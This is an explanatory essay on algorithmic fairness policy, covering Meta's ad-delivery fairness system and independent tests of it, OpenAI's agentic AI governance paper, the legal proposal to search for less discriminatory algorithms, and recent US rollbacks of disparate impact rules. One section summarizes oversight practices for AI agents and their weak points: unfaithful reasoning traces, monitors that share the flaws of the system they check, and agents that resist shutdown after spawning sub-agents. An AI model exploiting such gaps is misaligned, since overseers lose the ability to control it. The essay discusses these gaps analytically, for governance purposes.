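Bogen is the first of the white paper's nine authors. On the technical paper by Timmaraju and colleagues, she is eleventh of twelve and not among the seven engineers credited with equal contributions. This suggests that she worked more on policy and on explaining the system than on building the algorithm. Much of the white paper is about policy questions, such as whether the eligible audience is the right baseline if some groups are less interested in a given job. Meta says several dozen people worked on ad fairness over several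 years, so neither paper shows which decisions were hers.

### What outside tests found

Aleksandra Korolova, who had worked with Bogen on the 2019 study, helped run the first independent test of the system on real ads. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran each ad twice, once labeled as a housing ad, which turns the system on, and once without the label. They used ads for things like golf, hair products and college courses because Meta's rules forbid running actual housing ads without the label.

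The system consistently reduced racial skew. The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, and fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15 with it. The researchers had to estimate the eligible audience from the ads that ran with the system on, so those ads may look somewhat closer to the target than they were. There was less room to improve on gender, because the variance was already under 5% in 15 of 18 cases without the system.

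Across all 36 pairs of ads, however, the system reduced the number of people reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching each thousand people by 12%. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, both groups saw less of it. Lawyers and ethicists call this leveling down, because it narrows a gap without helping anybody.

Imana and colleagues also found weaknesses in the settlement. It counts views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would count as perfectly balanced. It also counts ads equally, whatever their size. Meta could meet the 10% target for race while ignoring the largest 19% of ads, which in a sample of political ads accounted for 79% of views. There is no evidence that Meta has done this, and in its white paper Meta expected the system to work better on large ads than on small ones. But an outsider would struggle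 to check, and even the official reviewer, a consulting firm that Meta pays, works from totals that Meta supplies.

As an alternative, the researchers divided an ad's budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and ran a separate campaign for each group. This reached more people in every group for the same money, so the extra cost of Meta's system seems avoidable. But the method uses race and gender directly, and Meta had already objected in its white paper that this may be impossible where the rules forbid it. Imana and colleagues reply that Meta could split the budgets itself, using the same kind of estimates it already makes. Courts would have to decide whether that is lawful.

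Ebadolahi (2025) drew on this research in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an Upturn guide for lawyers and regulators, and concluded that the system "falls short." She wanted platforms to count people reached, release enough data for independent audits and cover every protected trait. Meta's white paper had described a system that would also balance ads by age, but Ebadolahi found that it still covered only race and gender.

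The Justice Department said court oversight would last through June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then.

### Who changed Meta's ads?

The ad study cannot have prompted the housing department's charge, which came first. Upturn had also already argued in its 2018 court brief that Facebook itself helped steer housing ads. Facebook had responded to the charge by saying that the government had no evidence on ad delivery, and within days the study provided public measurements of it. Meta's white paper cites the study as an early source of the concern that the new system was meant to address.

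The best evidence for the effect of the government's case comes from ads that the settlement did not cover. Meta voluntarily promised to extend the system to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues ran their hair-product ad without a label, 60% to 65% of its audience was Black. With the housing label, the figure fell to 43% or 44%, close to the estimated eligible share. With a job or credit label, it was 55% to 60%, not much different from having no label. This was only one ad, repeated on three audiences, and Meta may have improved the system since. Still, Meta had the same staff and technology for all three kinds of ad, and the obvious difference is that it had agreed to binding targets only for housing.

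Staff like Bogen probably contributed most by making a remedy workable. A court can order a company to reduce disparities, but somebody has to work out how to measure race without building a file on each user, and the government could not have done that without Meta's engineers and data. Some of this work began before the settlement, so Meta might have introduced a version of the system anyway. The results for job and credit ads are a reason to doubt that a voluntary version would have been as strong.

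### Robinson at OpenAI

There is much less information about Robinson's work at OpenAI. *A Book Talk with OpenAI's David Robinson* (2025), Harvard Law School's page for an event that March, describes him as a member of the company's Safety Systems team. He had previously started the Policy Planning function on its Global Affairs team.

Robinson is also a co-author of *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, which Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2023. The paper divides responsibility for AI agents, systems that can pursue complicated goals with little supervision, among the developer that trains the model, the deployer that builds a product on it, and the user. If a travel company sells a booking assistant that runs on OpenAI's model, for example, OpenAI is the developer, the travel company is the deployer and the customer is the user. Shavit and colleagues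 want at least one person or organization to be accountable for any direct harm an agent causes.

They propose seven practices. Developers and deployers should test whether an agent is suitable for a task, and limit what it can do or require a person's approval for important actions. They should give it sensible default behavior, such as asking when it is unsure what the user wants. Users should be able to follow what the agent is doing, and a second AI system can monitor it. People should also be able to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it, and to shut it down.

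Each practice has open questions. People who approve many actions may start approving them without looking. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, and an AI monitor may share the weaknesses of the system it is checking. Shutting an agent down can be difficult if it has started other agents or is halfway through a task that would be harmful to abandon.

The paper is a useful list of problems, but it proposes practices without showing that they work, and it does not commit OpenAI to adopting them. Its three parties also do not include people affected by someone else's use of an agent, such as a job applicant rejected by an employer's agent. This omission is surprising because Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* is about giving such people a say. The paper has so many coauthors that it is impossible to tell which parts Robinson wrote or whether he argued for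 something different.

### What insiders can change and what they can publish

Miles Brundage, who also co-wrote the paper, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as an adviser on preparing for very advanced AI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company's limits on publishing had become too much for him, though he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write them. He also worried about bias, because it is hard to be impartial about an organization while working closely with its people every day, and outsiders have good reason to doubt policy ideas from anyone with a financial interest.

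Meta's white paper gives some support to this worry. It cites the 2019 study as part of a line of research "positing" that differences between an ad's eligible and actual audiences must mean that the algorithm improperly relies on stereotypes. But Ali and colleagues had said explicitly that they did not consider every skew wrong. Bogen was an author of both papers. It is unclear who wrote the passage, but it is hard to imagine her describing her own research that way if she had still been at Upturn.

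In the white paper, Bogen and her coauthors wrote that the kind of adjustment the system makes does not necessarily change what advertisers pay. Outsiders who tested the system by buying $20 ads found an average increase of 12%. Meta has not disclosed what targets, if any, it applies to job and credit ads.

But Meta published far more about its system than outsiders could have discovered alone, including the formula for variance and the steps for estimating race. The 2025 researchers relied on those papers to design their test. Bogen's years at Meta therefore seem worthwhile, largely because the government could enforce a result and other people were still free to criticize it.

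Brundage still called working at OpenAI one of the most impactful things most people could do, and he credited his teams with starting its external testing program and producing its first published safety reports on new models. He thought policy research was more likely than safety and security work to be better done outside the company. If he is right, Robinson's move from Global Affairs to Safety Systems took him toward work that benefits more from being done inside, though the public may find it harder to trace the results of that work to him.

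## What rules do Bogen and Koepke want for AI systems?

Koepke and Bogen both want companies to check their own systems for unfair effects before outsiders discover those effects. Koepke wants to make this a legal duty. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that lenders, employers and housing providers should have to make a reasonable search for a less discriminatory algorithm before using a model that treats groups unequally. A less discriminatory algorithm is one that serves the same purpose about as well, but with a smaller gap between groups.

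### Equally accurate models

Black and colleagues argue that many different models can perform equally well on the same prediction task, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. A fairer model therefore isn't necessarily less accurate, although people often assume it must be because they think each task has one best model. If the best possible model is wrong about one person in a group of ten, that person could be any of the ten. Small choices during development, such as which records to train on, can change which person the model gets wrong.

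Two hypothetical lending models are tested on 500 past applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 300 applicants repaid or would have repaid, compared with 250 in group B.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, out of 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Approved from group A | 300 (60%) | 290 (58%) |
| Approved from group B | 210 (42%) | 240 (48%) |
| Group B's approval rate ÷ group A's | 0.70 | 0.83 |
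| Good borrowers refused | 120 | 110 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 80 | 90 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer Model 2, and may never train it.

A lender would object to the last row, because Model 2 approves ten more people who default, and a default may cost more than a good loan earns. Black and colleagues accept that a lender may need a stricter test than overall accuracy, such as requiring the same number of bad loans. Fewer models would pass that test, but many still would. Black and colleagues would make the lender justify its test, because a company that only had to cite its net revenue could reject almost any alternative.

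### Who would have to prove what

A disparate impact case usually has three steps. First, the person suing must show that the model disadvantages a protected group. The lender must then show that the model meets a legitimate business need. If the lender succeeds, the person suing can still win by identifying an alternative that would meet that need with less harm.

In the example, a rejected applicant from group B would have to find Model 2. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward ways of doing this require the lender's model or much of its training data, which few applicants have.

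Black and colleagues would therefore require the lender, at the second step, to prove that it had made a reasonable search for something like Model 2 before it could call Model 1 necessary. If the lender had searched and missed Model 2, the applicant could still present it at the third step.

To meet the duty, a company would need a way to collect or estimate applicants' race, sex and other protected traits. It would also need to test its model before and after launch, look for alternatives, write down why it stopped looking, and have a process for deciding when to switch. Some of this would take little extra work, because developers already use software to compare candidate models by accuracy and could have it report the gap between groups too.

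The proposal is a bigger legal change than Black and colleagues suggest. They find support for a duty to search for alternatives in older employment cases and in the word "necessity," but they also say that no court had addressed such a duty. Under the usual reading of the law, the person suing is responsible for that search, and the official commentary on the credit rules supported that reading.

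However, their argument about incentives is stronger than that of Scherer, King and Mrkonich, who proposed in a 2019 article that employers should be liable only for an alternative they "actually considered and rejected." Under that rule, an employer could avoid liability by never looking for alternatives.

Black and colleagues don't think searching for a fairer version can fix every model. Tenant-screening systems rely on eviction, criminal and credit records that past discrimination has shaped. A landlord who looks for the fairest way to combine those records may still end up with a system that nobody should use.

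### The Upstart test

The best real example involves Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to decide on consumer loans. After civil rights groups raised concerns, it agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. Koepke and his co-author Mingwei Hsu advised the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, one of the parties to the agreement, so they were not neutral. Their account uses only the monitor's public reports.

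The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then tried different combinations of inputs and different training settings. It used the uncertainty in Upstart's own performance measure to decide which alternatives performed well enough. The monitor reasoned that if nobody could be sure the original would score within 10 points of its average, an alternative inside that range was probably just as useful to the business. At least one alternative met this standard and significantly narrowed the gaps for both Black and Hispanic applicants.

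Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would make its models unacceptably less accurate. The search had also taken almost two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the model the monitor was trying to improve.

This is good evidence that fairer models exist in practice, but it also suggests that a duty to search for them could achieve little if companies decide what counts as equal performance. The monitor warned that if the permitted difference in performance is too small, elaborate testing risks becoming "window-dressing." Black and colleagues would make companies justify their choice of that difference, though a court would still have to decide how much accuracy a lender can reasonably be expected to give up.

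### How far can a search go?

Solon Barocas, who co-wrote the proposal, also worked on two papers about its limits. The first, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024), is about what should count as a fairer alternative.

Test scores alone cannot establish that one algorithm is less discriminatory than another. A rule that approved everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, and everyone who applied after the model's launch, would be perfectly accurate on the old data and have no gap between groups on the new data, but it would be useless for deciding on the next applicant. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate as the original on future applicants, with a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to use judgment, for example by being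 suspicious of a very complex model that beats a simple one only on data both sides have already seen.

Another problem is that a lender may choose between two models that look identical before launch, then learn from a year of new applications that the other would have been fairer. That is a good reason to switch models, but a weaker reason to say the lender did wrong. Laufer and colleagues leave this tension for courts to resolve.

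They are more optimistic about what is mathematically possible. A perfect model would approve exactly the people who repay, which in the example means 60% of group A and 50% of group B. Closing that gap would require only 50 mistakes, such as refusing 50 good borrowers from group A. Equal approval rates would therefore have to reduce accuracy only if a model were already right about more than 950 people, and a model that is right about 800 is far below that. This proves only that a better set of decisions exists, and the lender may not have the information to find it.

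Finding the fairest model is also "NP-hard," which means no known method can do it quickly in every large case. But Laufer and colleagues prove that a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close. They also tried a simple search on a standard dataset, training up to 100 versions of a model and picking the one with the smallest gap. On average, this reduced the gap on new data without making the model less useful.

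Critics have also worried that a search might never end. One complained on a financial services blog that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed." In *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025) propose ending the search when the expected benefit of training another model is less than its cost.

Suppose another model costs $50 to train, and the company values each percentage-point reduction in the gap at $5,000. It can stop once it expects the next model to narrow the gap by less than 0.01 points. The company cannot know the expected reduction exactly, but Hays and colleagues show how to use the models trained so far to calculate an upper limit that is very likely to hold. The company could show this limit to a court. On public credit and housing data, the gains fell to hundredths of a percent per model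 after about 60 models, and in several cases became tiny after fewer than 10.

This convincingly answers the fear of an endless search, but it leaves companies some room for abuse. The company chooses the $5,000 figure, and a low one would let it stop almost immediately. The calculation also covers only the company's chosen training process, so a lender could prove that more retraining is pointless without considering whether to drop one of its inputs.

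### The law since 2025

Federal policy has moved against Koepke's proposal. In Executive Order 14281, dated April 23, 2025, President Trump told agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of rules that include disparate impact liability, according to ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB finalizes rule to revise fair lending enforcement* (2026).

The reversal is clearest in credit. In 2024, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that lenders' testing should include searches for less discriminatory alternatives. But on April 22, 2026, it issued a rule that removed the "effects test" from its credit regulation and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate impact (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, traces the deleted wording to 1977 (*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*).

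The rule took effect on July 21. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement. The bureau expected the rule to reduce lenders' costs, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews major rules for Congress, reported that it had no data to estimate by how much.

In January, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed to delete its disparate impact rules under the Fair Housing Act and let the courts decide questions of disparate impact. That proposal was still not final in August, when HUD proposed similar cuts to its rules for organizations it funds. The Justice Department had made similar cuts to its own funding rules in December 2025.

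HUD argues that the threat of liability pushes organizations to study outcomes by race and then change them, which may itself be unconstitutional discrimination. This objection applies to the central part of Koepke's idea. Black and colleagues had anticipated part of it. In their proposal, developers use race to compare whole models, but the chosen model never sees any applicant's race, and no applicant has a right to be judged by one model rather than another. The proposal therefore differs from a quota, but a court could still object to a company choosing a model because of its racial effects. In 2024, Black and colleagues treated the idea that disparate impact is unconstitutional as speculative and left it out of their analysis, which they could not do now.

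But the agencies cannot repeal the underlying laws. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination statute, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that it applies under the Fair Housing Act. Workers, tenants and mortgage applicants can therefore still sue. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) predicts the biggest effects in other areas, including credit cards, most car loans and personal loans. Those would include much of the lending for which the Upstart search was a model.

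State laws also remain in force. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey as states that keep strict rules. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate impact regulations in December 2025. A state court or regulator now seems more likely than a federal agency to be the first to require a search.

### Bogen's work at CDT

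Koepke's proposed duty depends on demographic data. On this point, Black and colleagues cite Bogen's 2019 paper on sensitive data and the report she co-wrote at Meta. She has continued that work at CDT, which launched its AI Governance Lab in November 2023 with her as its head. Governments and companies were quickly writing rules for AI, and CDT wanted people with technical knowledge to represent the public in those discussions.

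In *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity* (2024), a guide for companies and public agencies, Bogen described ways to look for gaps between groups without keeping a permanent record of everyone's race, such as surveying volunteers or estimating traits only for groups of people. She recommended strictly limiting who can use the data and for what, and consulting the communities it describes. The guide is more practical than her 2019 paper, which mainly explained why companies struggled to do this. But the less a company knows about individuals, the harder it is to spot problems affecting small groups, as with Meta's housing ads.

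*Assessing AI* (2025), by Bogen and others at the lab, addresses the vagueness of the word "audit" by sorting assessments according to how broad their questions are and how independent the assessor is. A broad assessment might ask what harm a hiring tool could cause, while a narrow one might ask whether it selects women and men at similar rates. Each can miss what the other would find. If a law simply requires an audit, the result may be a narrow check by someone the company pays. Under Meta's settlement, for example, the reviewer used totals supplied by Meta to check whether ads met agreed targets, and had no reason to ask whether those targets were right.

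Bogen's more recent work is about AI assistants that remember their users. In a January 2026 essay for *MIT Technology Review*, she and her CDT colleague Ruchika Joshi warned that details from one part of a person's life could affect another. A conversation about a grocery list might later influence which health insurance options the assistant offers. They wanted developers to separate memories kept for different purposes, let people see and delete what the assistant has stored, and set protective defaults so users don't have to manage everything themselves.

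Some companies had already taken steps in this direction. Anthropic's Claude kept separate memories for separate projects, and OpenAI said ChatGPT kept health conversations apart from others. The essay mentioned these features, so they are not evidence that companies followed its advice.

Bogen compares personalized assistants with personalized advertising. In both, a company collects details about people to predict what they will respond to, and nobody can easily see what other people get. The comparison holds well for unequal treatment, since an assistant that has inferred a user's sex or race could suggest different jobs to people with the same qualifications, much as Facebook's software skewed job ads. It also gives reason to worry about the company's incentives, particularly if ads pay for the assistant.

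The ad case is less useful as a guide to the remedy. Meta could compare an ad's viewers with its eligible audience, but an assistant writes a different answer for each person, and there may be no obvious baseline for a fair set of answers. Users also want some differences, such as restaurant suggestions that take account of a wheelchair. Outside researchers could still set up two test accounts whose histories differ in only one trait and use each to ask the assistant for career advice, much as Bogen and her colleagues once ran pairs of ads. But judging whether the advice differed in a way that mattered would be much harder than counting views.
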